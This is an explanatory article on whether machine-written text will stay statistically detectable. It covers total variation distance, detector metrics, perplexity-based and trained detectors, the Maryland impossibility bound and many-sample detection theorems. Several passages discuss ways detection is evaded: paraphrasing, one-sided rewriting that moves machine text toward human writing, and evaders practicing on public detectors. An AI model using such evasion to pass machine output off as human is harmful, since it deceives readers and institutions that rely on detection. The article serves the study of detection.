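# Will machine outputs stay statistically distinguishable from human ones?

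## What it means to tell machine output from human output

AI-text detection is the attempt to determine, from a finished piece of writing, whether it was written by a person or by a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Similar tools exist for images and sound. At the end of 2026, the best detectors do very well on ordinary prose of several hundred words. There are three main views on whether this will last. Some researchers think detection must eventually fail, because a good enough imitation of human writing leaves nothing to detect. Others expect it to last, because models may always differ from people in some respect, and even a slight difference can be detected given enough text. A third view is that only output marked by its generator as it is written will stay identifiable.

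A forecast is hard because the generators, the detectors and the human writers all keep changing. After OpenAI released GPT 5.4 in March 2026, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, had it write scientific abstracts and ran them through Pangram, a leading commercial detector. Pangram flagged only 34% of them as wholly or partly machine-written, though it was near-perfect on older models. In May the company released a new version, and the detection rate rose sharply. (Pangram had itself reported catching 99.5% of GPT 5.4's output. Ren and colleagues could not explain the gap, but suspect text length or their choice of prompt and data.)

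Human writing drifts more slowly, but its drift may be harder to deal with because it is now expensive to collect recent text that certainly came from people. Ren and colleagues simulated the problem using abstracts written before chatbots. They trained a small classifier on writing from 2010, and it wrongly flagged about 14% of human sentences from that year and about 27% of those from 2020. A detector with far more training data may stay accurate for longer. One such detector, Pangram, gave an estimate of AI use in 2025 abstracts that was close to the estimate from a method designed to cope with drift.

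### Two distributions over texts

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes human and machine writing as two lotteries, each of which gives every possible text some probability of being drawn. The detector is given one text and has to guess which lottery it came from.

Suppose there are only three possible replies to the question "How was the hotel?", with these probabilities:

| Reply | Human | Machine |
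|---|---|---|
| A: "Fine, bit loud." | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B: "It was good." | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C: "It was a truly delightful stay." | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two columns are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns in each row, which here is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. A TV of 0 means the two sources produce text with identical probabilities, and a TV of 1 means no text could come from both. TV also limits how accurate any detector can be. If human and machine texts are equally common, even a detector that used the exact probabilities in this table would be right only 65% of the time.

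Nobody can write out such a table for real prose, and it would have no single human column anyway. Schnell points out that a schoolchild's exam answer and a scientist's writing in a second language don't come from one stable source. The machine column also changes with the model, its version and the prompt. So each pairing of a kind of human text with a kind of machine text has its own TV, and there is no single TV for human and machine writing in general.

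### How to read a detector's results

A detector scores each text by how likely it is to be machine-made and flags those that score above a threshold someone has chosen. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags.

A detector might score reply A lowest and reply C highest. If only C is above the threshold, the TPR is 50% and the FPR is 20%. Lowering the threshold to include B raises the TPR to 80% and the FPR to 50%. In both cases the gap between the two rates is 0.3, which is the TV, and no threshold can make the gap wider. So if a detector reaches a TPR of 97% with almost no false positives, the TV for those collections of text must be about 0.97 or more. A poor result is much weaker evidence that the TV is low, because a better detector might exist.

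AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text above a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The hotel detector has an AUROC of about 0.70.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.70 can still miss nearly all machine output when its FPR has to be low. Suppose a school will tolerate an FPR of only 1%. People write reply C a fifth of the time, so the detector can't flag every copy of it. It could flag one copy in twenty at random, which would lower the FPR to 1% but also lower the TPR to 2.5%. The same thing happens with real detectors. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark of human texts and machine rewrites, warns that a detector can keep a respectable AUROC while catching almost nothing at a low FPR.

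Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, has a similar flaw because it doesn't separate false flags from misses. On a test set that is half human and half machine, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts and misses 5% of machine texts is 95% accurate. So is one that never flags a human text and misses 10% of machine texts. On 10,000 essays written by honest students, the first detector would wrongly flag 500 and the second would flag none. The useful figure is therefore the TPR at a fixed, low FPR. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) used an FPR of 0.01%, or one human text in ten thousand, the lowest they had the computing power to test properly.

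A detector's threshold can also be wrong when its scores are good. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) describes a detector trained for Kazakh that ranked machine text above human text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, but had a misplaced threshold. A common remedy is to set the threshold on human documents alone. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used about 80,000 of them and chose the score that only 1% exceeded. The FPR also depends on which verdicts count as flags. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which includes essays from before ChatGPT, the detector GPTZero had a very low FPR when only its "AI" label counted. The rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts counted too.

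Many detectors display a result such as "98% AI-generated". Schnell notes that this number could be a rescaled score, or the share of sentences that look machine-made. It is not necessarily the probability that a machine wrote the text. That probability also depends on how common machine text is among the texts being checked.

### Three kinds of post-hoc detector

Post-hoc detection means judging an output's origin from the finished output alone, without any mark added by the generator. One family of methods measures how predictable the text is to a language model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next into one number. If the model gave the three tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same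 as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Machine text tends to have low perplexity, so the simplest detector flags text whose perplexity is below a set threshold.

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) improved on this by measuring how small changes to a text affect its probability. A second model blanks out about 15% of the words and fills them in again, making up to a hundred altered copies this way. The detector then compares the log probability of the original with the average for the copies. Text from a model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability, so most changes make it less likely, while changes to human text can make it more or less likely. On fake news articles by the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type. In its main form, the method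 needs the suspected model's own probabilities, which were not available for ChatGPT.

Perplexity also fails when the request was odd. If a user asks GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, the reply will look surprising to any model that hasn't seen the request, and a simple perplexity test will classify it as human. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. Their detector, Binoculars, divides the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a closely related model at the same points in the text. A strange topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low if a machine chose the words. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine text. In their tests, it caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false positive rate of 0.01%,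 without any training on ChatGPT output.

Trained classifiers learn the difference from labelled examples. Developers typically collect text from before 2022, which they can safely assume people wrote, and have a language model rewrite each piece. They then train a network to separate the originals from the rewrites. Pangram's developers did this with millions of texts. When the test texts resemble the training texts, such classifiers can exceed 99% accuracy, according to Ren and colleagues. They do worse on text from unfamiliar models. One classifier trained on output from Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of the text from gpt-oss-120b.

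It is also possible just to ask a general language model. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta did this when critics accused the author of a prize story of using AI: it asked Claude, and was widely mocked. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, argue that Granta was merely a few months early. They gave models a simple prompt and a single document, with no tools and no examples. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, which put it level with Pangram 4.1. (One of the authors works for Pangram, which has little to gain from this result.)

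Language models have only recently become good at telling machine text from human text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from three generations as judges. Mean accuracy was 52% for the models of 2023 and early 2024, barely better than chance, and 93.7% for those of 2026. The oldest models labeled nearly every text human. The middle generation tended to mislabel too many human texts as machine-written, and most of the newest models made few errors of either kind.

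### Base models, post-training and mixed text

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Most of that text was written by people, so training moves the model's distribution towards the human one. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. People may prefer answers that a typical person would not write, so this stage can move the distribution away again. Binoculars uses one model of each kind, Falcon-7B and its post-trained version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The distinction matters for any forecast because the chatbots people use are post-trained. Mitchell and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training on preferences might weaken any link between a model's size and how closely its output resembles human text.

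Researchers don't agree on how to label mixed text, to which both a person and a model contributed ideas or wording. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and in one set the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded every edit while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, most of them with a model's help, so they could label each token as human, AI or mixed. But judging a whole document still depends on what share of AI tokens one accepts, so the same text can pass under one policy and fail under another. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, suspect that much of the dispute over whether detection is possible comes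 from differing assumptions like these.

A text's ideas and wording can also come from different sources. Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector that uses only an outline of each document, which removes most of the wording. They then had people write 50 stories from outlines of machine-written stories. The outline detector flagged 68% of these as AI, while Pangram 4, which analyzes the prose, flagged 8%. The two detectors measure different things, so neither figure is simply a mistake.

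### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Most arguments about detection concern whether a detector can classify a single text, and the answer depends heavily on the text's length and genre. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested detectors on short social media posts about disasters, with machine versions written by a small model fine-tuned for the task. Across fourteen set-ups, the AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, which is no better than guessing. At a threshold meant to keep false positives low, the best detector caught 3.6% of the machine posts.

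Estimating how much of a large body of text is machine-made is easier than identifying which documents are, because the estimate can be corrected for the detector's average error rates. Suppose a detector flags 80% of machine text and 2% of human text, and it flags 21.5% of a collection. The true machine-made share is then (21.5 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 25%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies a much more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. That estimate depends on the error rates, which come partly from pages older than 2022 and partly from labelled test sets, and which may become less accurate as the web changes.

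Detecting a watermark is a separate problem. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a generator adds to its output and that anyone with the key can test for. Finding one is strong evidence that the output came from a machine, but its absence shows little because many models don't add one.

Finally, no detector can determine who is responsible for a text. In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied. Rajendhran and colleagues recount that the newspaper's opinion editor defended the piece by saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own, but gave no evidence from the writing process. Their outline detector classified the ideas as AI-generated too, though they stress that this is a prediction, not evidence of how he wrote the piece. Even a full record of the drafting would not show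 whether he had broken any rule, because that depends on what the newspaper allowed. Schnell drafted parts of his own paper on detection with GPT-5.6 Pro, described the model's contributions in it, and took full responsibility for the result.

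## The argument that detection must fail as models improve

The argument starts from texts that a person and a language model are equally likely to write. A detector cannot tell from such a text which of them wrote it. Models learn to write by imitating people, so a better model should produce more of these texts. If the imitation ever became exact, a detector could do no better than chance.

In March 2023 the computer scientists Soheil Feizi, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and three colleagues at the University of Maryland turned this into a theorem. It sets an upper limit on any detector's performance that depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. "There is an upper bound on our detectors that fundamentally limits them," Feizi said in the University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023), and he thought it "very unlikely" that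 anyone would develop reliable ones.

### The ceiling on every detector

The proof uses the fact that TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two columns of probabilities, is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. In the hotel example, the machine writes reply C with probability 0.5 and people write it with probability 0.2, so the set containing only C has a gap of 0.3. Adding reply B leaves the gap at 0.3, because both sources write B equally often. Adding reply A reduces it to zero. No set has a gap larger than 0.3, so the TV is 0.3.

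At any given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its TPR is the probability that a machine text falls in that set, and its FPR is the probability that a human text does. The gap between the two rates therefore can't exceed the TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The inequality makes no assumption about how the detector works, so it applies even to detectors that nobody has built yet. When TV is small, any detector must either miss many machine texts or wrongly flag many human ones. If TV were 0.1, a detector that caught 90% of machine texts would have to flag at least 80% of human ones.

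Getting from here to AUROC takes a little geometry. Plot the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves, and the AUROC is the area under the curve. For a perfect detector, that area is the whole unit square. The inequality keeps the curve on or below the line TPR = FPR + TV, which cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the square. The triangle's two short sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. What remains is the Maryland bound:

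AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest possible accuracy, half human and half machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 95% |

Here too, a detector can have a respectable AUROC but a poor TPR. A detector with an AUROC of 0.875 at a TV of 0.5 would miss about half of all machine text at an FPR of 1%. A school that wanted to catch 90% of machine essays while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones would need a TV of at least 0.89, which means the human and machine distributions could overlap very little.

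The best detector may fall short of these ceilings. The hotel replies have a TV of 0.3, which allows an AUROC of up to 0.755, but the best detector reaches only about 0.70. The best detector's AUROC also has a floor of 1/2 + TV/2, because its ROC curve must touch the line TPR = FPR + TV somewhere. So the best detector does no better than chance only when TV is exactly zero.

Critics found a technical gap in the theorem. Computers draw tokens using a pseudorandom generator, and a short starting number, the seed, determines its entire output. For a given prompt, a model can therefore produce only as many texts as there are seeds, and a person is extremely unlikely to write one of them by accident. Strictly speaking, TV is then almost 1 and the ceiling disappears. The Maryland group replied that a detector could exploit this only by working out the seed, which good generators make computationally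 infeasible. They proved that the ceiling rises by a negligible amount for any detector that runs in a reasonable time. The reply seems right, and the objection matters little in practice.

### Why training should bring the distributions together

The ceiling on detection is low only if TV is small, so the argument also needs a reason to expect TV to shrink. Its defenders point to how language models learn. During pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, the penalty at each point in a human text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is the cross-entropy.

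A model's cross-entropy on human text is the entropy of human writing, the part no model could predict, plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from human writing. The divergence is the average, over human texts, of log(*P*/*Q*), where *P* is the probability of the text under the human distribution and *Q* is its probability under the model. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training can't change the entropy of human writing, so when it lowers the cross-entropy, it lowers the divergence by the same amount.

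For the hotel replies, with natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.27. The unit is the nat. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the TV:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Here the upper bound on TV is 0.37, and the true TV is 0.3. If the divergence goes to zero, TV must too.

Ganie (2025) combines these points in *Uncertainty in Authorship* to argue that detection becomes "information-theoretically impossible" in the limit. Training minimizes the divergence, more data and larger models bring it closer to zero, and by Pinsker's inequality TV then approaches zero too. Ganie also proposes a trade-off, by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, in which greater certainty about authorship makes writing less natural. He assumes this trade-off instead of deriving it, and his conclusion about detection doesn't depend on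 it.

Ganie's subtitle makes a weaker claim, that *perfect* detection is mathematically impossible. This is true, but it was also true of the weakest early models. As Schnell explains, perfect detection requires a TV of exactly 1, which means no overlap. The formula that language models use to turn scores into probabilities gives every token some chance of appearing, so a model could in principle write any human text. The overlap could still be so small that nobody would ever see a detector make a mistake. The forecast depends on whether TV gets close to zero, and a TV slightly below 1 is not evidence of that.

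Post-processing the texts cannot increase the TV between human and machine writing. Counting words, computing perplexity or running the text through a neural network may discard some of the separation between the two sources, but can't add any. The same applies to a program that rewrites every text, human and machine alike. If a detector did better on the rewritten texts than the original TV allows, then the rewriting program and the detector together would form a detector for the original texts that exceeds the limit, which is impossible.

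This rule holds only when texts from both sources go through the same process. Rewriting only the machine text can raise or lower TV. For example, a tool that put everything in capital letters would make its output trivial to detect, even if the original had been indistinguishable from human text.

One-sided rewriting could also bring machine text closer to human text. Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that repeated rewriting, guided by enough samples of human writing, can bring the distribution of machine text as close as desired to a human target. They assume that human and machine answers come from the same finite set of acceptable wordings, and that rewriting can reach all of them. They also assume that either a single parameter describes human writing across prompts or some available rewriting rule leaves human writing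 statistically unchanged. These assumptions are strong because they already guarantee that rewriting can reach human writing, and the paper includes no experiment that tests them on real prose.

### How close is close enough

If TV becomes small, detectors must fail, but the ceiling itself gives no reason to think that TV is falling. Schnell similarly points out that the formula describes how much a particular observation can reveal about its source, and doesn't imply that detection must always fail.

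The Maryland group looked for evidence that TV falls as models improve. In a toy language with sequences of three tokens, where they could calculate TV exactly, larger networks came closer to the distribution they were imitating. For real text they used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes in 2019. They trained a classifier on each size's output, in passages of 25 to 100 tokens, and estimated TV as the gap between the classifier's TPR and FPR. The estimates fell as the models got larger.

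This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a classifier's gap is only a lower limit on the total variation (TV) distance. The gap may have narrowed only because the classifier missed more of the difference between human and machine text. The passages were also very short, and GPT-2 was a base model that had learned only to imitate human text.

Length is a bigger problem for the argument from training. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so it grows with length. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a TV of 0.1 or less, the total divergence must be no more than 0.02 nats. That averages 0.00004 nats per token for a text of 500 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words.

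| Divergence per token (nats) | Total over 500 tokens (nats) | Pinsker's limit on TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.004 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.00004 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

TV cannot exceed 1, so the first two rows give no information. Even if a laboratory reduced its model's divergence tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01 nats per token, the inequality would not rule out near-perfect detection.

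A model that met the condition in the last row would have a perplexity on human text within 0.004% of the lowest that any model could achieve. If the lowest possible perplexity were 10, the model would need to reach 10.0004. For a text of 5,000 tokens, it would have to come ten times closer.

This doesn't show that detection will last, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. TV can be tiny even when the divergence is large. For example, a model might match human writing exactly, except that one human text in a hundred contains a quirk that the model produces with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. The divergence is about 1.1 nats, so Pinsker's inequality allows a TV of up to 0.74, but the actual TV is 0.01 and a detector would be almost useless. A model whose divergence is far above 0.00004 nats per token might therefore still be undetectable. But predicting this requires evidence about TV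 itself, which a falling training loss doesn't provide.

Ganie's argument treats human writing as a single distribution, and pretraining pulls a model towards the mixture of writers in its training data. Individual writers can be very far from that mixture. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, with no list of candidates, and it correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them. If single authors are that recognizable, even a perfect copy of the web's average prose could differ noticeably from the essays of one class. The Maryland bound does apply to any pair of distributions, including one class of students and a model trained to write like them, but one would still have to show that TV is small for that pair.

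Finally, post-training and sampling can both move the models people use away from human writing again. Chatbots have a temperature setting, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Ganie presents this as a way to make output more varied and human, but it also works against his argument. If a model matched human writing exactly at the temperature of 1 that its training assumes, any other temperature would generally spoil the match. The theorem about training concerns a model that hasn't been altered after pretraining, and suspicious essays rarely come from such a model.

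### What today's detectors imply about TV

The inequality that limits how well a detector can perform at a given TV also means that every successful detector sets a lower bound on TV. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon achieved a TPR of 97% at an FPR of 0.01%, so TV was at least about 0.97 for those collections. At the end of 2026, after years of rapid progress in language models, human and machine documents in these benchmarks hardly overlapped.

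That floor applies to the two collections, not to writing in general. The documents averaged 751 words, longer than a typical social media post. The collections could also differ in ways unrelated to who wrote them. Dates are an obvious possibility, since most text reliably known to be human is older than ChatGPT. Desai and colleagues checked this by changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents. The strongest models changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on the prose, no more than they changed when given the same prompt again.

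Recent text is harder to judge. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram labeled human. Nobody could confirm who wrote them, so some of the flagged articles may have been machine-written.

A pooled figure could also obscure one new model that writes much more like a person. GPT 5.4 seemed to be such a model until Pangram's May 2026 update showed that its text had differed from human writing all along.

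Another experiment bears indirectly on convergence. Desai and colleagues asked models which laboratory had produced a text, using stories, news articles and op-eds. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If that rate holds for each laboratory, the TV between any two of them is at least 0.96. As with ordinary distance, the TV between two distributions can't exceed the sum of their TVs to a third. So at most one of the three laboratories can be less than 0.48 from any given human distribution.

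That is hard to reconcile with the idea that every laboratory's models are converging on human writing. Some models do resemble one another. The judges usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that some developers may be training on other companies' output. If so, this makes models more alike without bringing them closer to human writing.

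More capable models have also been better detectors. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a model's general capability and its accuracy in judging who supplied a text's prose and ideas. The theoretical ceiling on detection applies to these models too, so the trend can't continue if the total variation distance between human and machine text falls toward zero. But it does show that the weak detectors of a few years ago were far below the ceiling, so their failures were poor evidence of what was theoretically possible.

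### The predictions of 2023 and later versions

Feizi's forecast was specific enough to check. In a 2023 Washington Post column, *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That's a Big Problem For Teachers*, he proposed that a detector used on students should wrongly flag no more than 0.01% of human texts. "At this point, it's impossible," he said. He expected the standard to become even harder to meet as models improved, because the distributions of human and machine text were converging.

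Detectors have instead improved. Binoculars already worked at a false positive rate of 0.01% in its developers' tests in 2024. In 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon falsely flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them. These counts are too small to firmly establish a rate of 0.01%, since the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.05% for Gemini and 0.03% for Pangram. Even so, Feizi was wrong about the trend for unaltered documents of ordinary length.

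These tests don't fully meet his standard. He wanted detectors tested on real student essays covering different topics and writing styles, with failures reported for each group of students as well as overall. The figure from Desai and colleagues mixes student essays with news, fiction and academic writing, and leaves out all text in other languages. Even if the average is very low, the rate for one group could be much higher.

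Other parts of what Feizi said in 2023 have held up better. He thought nobody could ever reliably tell whether a person or a machine wrote a single random sentence. Recent results on short texts are consistent with this, including the chance-level scores on social media posts about disasters. He also relied heavily on paraphrasing, which he said could make the best detector no better than a coin flip. Detectors' accuracy on unaltered text doesn't refute that claim, which is about people trying to avoid detection.

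Feizi's view was never the consensus. Furong Huang, a fellow computer scientist in his department at Maryland, argued in the same university article that detection could succeed given enough text. Her group had published its own theorem on detection three weeks after his.

By 2025 Feizi was making a narrower claim in public. In the blog post *Current AI Detectors are Not Ready*, Goforth quotes a *New York Times* report on a Maryland study of a dozen detection services, which wrongly flagged about 6.8% of human texts on average. Feizi concluded that "current detectors are not ready to be used in practice in schools". This is a judgment about the products of the time, and later ones could still be good enough.

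The strong version of the argument still has defenders. Ganie restated it in 2025, and Ponde and colleagues published a related theorem about rewriting in August 2026. Neither paper measures how much human and machine writing currently differ. Schnell uses the same mathematics to argue, more cautiously, that some error is unavoidable wherever the distributions overlap, but that only measurement can show how much they overlap.

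Ambuj Tewari (2025), a statistician at the University of Michigan, reaches a milder conclusion for a different reason. He argued in *Fortune* that detectors are "unlikely to gain a lasting upper hand" because a detection tool has to be publicly available to be useful, which lets people who want to evade it practice on it. He expects detectors to improve, but never to become perfect or to be enough on their own to enforce a rule. His argument doesn't require human and machine writing to converge, so it could be right even if the unaltered output of every model stayed easy to detect.

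## The argument that detection can last

A difference too small to show where one text came from can be obvious across a hundred texts. Furong Huang's group at Maryland based its reply to Feizi's theorem on this. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted that a single text is very hard to judge when the TV is small. But someone who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can look at all of its posts together. The TV between collections of human posts and collections of machine posts approaches 1 as the collections grow, even if the TV between single posts is tiny.

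### How many passages it takes

The theorem applies to independent passages that all come from the same source. If the total variation distance (TV) between single human and machine passages is a fixed δ > 0, on the order of 1/δ² passages are enough for reliable detection.

Because the total variation distance between human and machine passages is δ, there is a set of passages that a machine passage is more likely to belong to than a human one, by exactly δ. The test used in the proof only counts how many passages in a collection belong to this set. It flags the collection as machine-written if the count is closer to the machine average than to the human one.

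Suppose 30% of human passages and 40% of machine passages have the feature, and no other feature separates them better. The TV is then 0.1. In a collection of 100 passages, an average of 30 have the feature if humans wrote them and 40 if a machine did. The test therefore flags a collection if more than 35 passages have the feature, and a coin toss decides if exactly 35 do.

| Passages in the collection | Human collections wrongly flagged | Machine collections missed |
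|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 25 | 32% | 27% |
| 100 | 14% | 15% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Increasing the number of passages from 100 to 500 widens the gap between the two averages from 10 to 50, but the typical chance variation in the count rises only from just under 5 to just under 11.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that each error rate is at most e^(−nδ²/2). This guarantee is cautious. At a TV of 0.1 it takes about 920 passages to promise errors below 1%, although 500 or so are enough in the example. At a TV of 0.01 it takes about 92,000. (Their formula for AUROC gives smaller numbers, because it assumes that the best detector always reaches the Maryland ceiling. The hotel example shows that it needn't, but correcting this still leaves a requirement on the order of 1/δ².)

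Some differences take far less text to detect. If a tenth of machine passages contained a phrase that no person ever wrote, the TV would again be 0.1, but 44 passages per collection would be enough to catch 99% of machine collections with no false flags. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound which implies that, at a TV of 0.1, any detector needs at least 38 passages to get both error rates down to 1%.

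Chakraborty and colleagues also tested detectors on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, along with machine versions by models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. As the passages got longer, the AUROC of off-the-shelf detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9. OpenAI had reported a similar effect of length in 2019. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it saw two passages from the same source instead of one. If the classifier's scores were normally distributed, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else about the paired data probably helped.

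### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem holds the TV distance δ fixed, but much of the dispute is about whether δ will shrink. Each time δ halves, the investigator needs four times as much text for the same accuracy. In the counting test, error rates are about 14 to 15% with 100 passages at a δ of 0.1, 400 at 0.05 or 10,000 at 0.01. If δ falls as fast as 1/√n while the collection grows, the extra text doesn't improve detection. The investigator also may not have extra text, since a student doesn't write more essays when a new model comes out.

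The theorem is also about the best possible detector, which knows what feature to count. Averaging scores over more samples doesn't help a detector that picks up no signal, such as the ones Zhou and Zhan tried on disaster posts, which scored at chance.

Independence is a bigger assumption, because sentences in an essay share a topic and an author's habits, so the tenth usually adds less evidence than the first. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to linked passages, using a number ρ for how strongly each passage depends on the earlier ones, and concluded that detection remains possible for any δ above zero. But under their formula, when every passage in a single text depends on the ones before it, the proof works only if ρ is less than about half of δ. At a TV of 0.1, a ρ of 0.05 is already too high, and adding pages doesn't help. Detection might still succeed then, but the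 theorem no longer guarantees it. Schnell notes more generally that more text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that its error need not approach zero without further assumptions about how the two sources differ.

People also differ from one another. The 30% in the example above is an average over human writers, and someone who uses the feature in 40% of passages looks exactly like the machine. More text makes a false flag more likely. With 500 passages, the test wrongly flags that person about 99% of the time.

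Garland (2026) builds the argument of *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* on this problem. A university has to decide whether a particular student wrote a particular essay, without knowing how that student usually writes. With a single essay and a small δ, the many-samples theorem gives no useful guarantee. Suppose the student who writes most like the machine is at a TV of 0.05 from it, and the university wants an FPR of at most 1% for every student. Then no detector that sees only the essay can catch more than 6% of machine-written submissions. Nobody has measured that distance, and Garland's figures are illustrative. A university could partly solve the problem by building a profile of each student's writing from several submissions.

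Chakraborty and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from human diversity. They think this diversity will make human writing very hard for a model to match exactly, which would keep δ above zero. Both arguments can be right, because a model could write almost exactly like some people and still be distinguishable from people as a whole.

Detection requires still more text when a collection mixes human and machine passages, and Wu and colleagues include the human share in their bounds. If humans wrote half the passages in a suspect collection, δ is effectively halved and the investigator needs four times as many passages.

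So the theorem is most useful against a bot account or a spam site with thousands of posts, and least useful for one short essay. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) similarly concludes that claims that detection is possible or impossible need additional context about the problem.

### Estimating the machine-made share of a large collection

Correcting for a detector's error rates can show how much of a large mixed collection is machine-made, even when the signal is very weak. Suppose a quarter of all web pages are machine-made, and the only available signal is the feature found in 30% of human texts and 40% of machine ones. The feature then appears in 32.5% of pages, and the machine-made share is (32.5 − 30) ÷ (40 − 30), or 25%. With a random sample of 220,000 pages, the estimate would usually be within two percentage points of the truth,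 though the feature is almost useless for judging any one page.

A bigger sample can't correct for a wrong error rate, however. If the feature really appeared in 31% of human pages, the same calculation would give 32.5% instead of 25%. Such mistakes matter much less with a stronger detector. If a detector flags 80% of machine text and 2% of human text, a one-point mistake about the human rate moves the estimate only from 25% to 26%.

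Early work of this kind looked at scientific writing. According to Visokay and colleagues, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated the share of machine-modified abstracts from shifts in word frequencies, without classifying individual papers. As an invented example, if a word appeared in 1% of abstracts before chatbots and appears in 11% of machine-edited ones, a rise to 3% overall implies that a fifth of abstracts are machine-edited. Yanai Elazar and Maria Antoniak (2026) instead used Pangram's labels for recent preprints and corrected the total for the detector's error rates. Other researchers studied peer reviews and Wikipedia articles, and subtracted an estimated false positive rate from the share of flagged texts to get a lower limit on the share that is machine-generated.

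Visokay and colleagues took more care over error rates in their study of the web, published in October 2026. They sampled pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Thirty of the snapshots are from before 2022, when there was very little machine text online, so the researchers could treat nearly every flag on those pages as a false positive.

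These control pages were essential because they revealed how often the study's main detector, an open version of Pangram, flagged human text. Its threshold was meant to give a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts, but the detector flagged 4.5% of the old web pages in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language. The errors clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. As a check, Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged.

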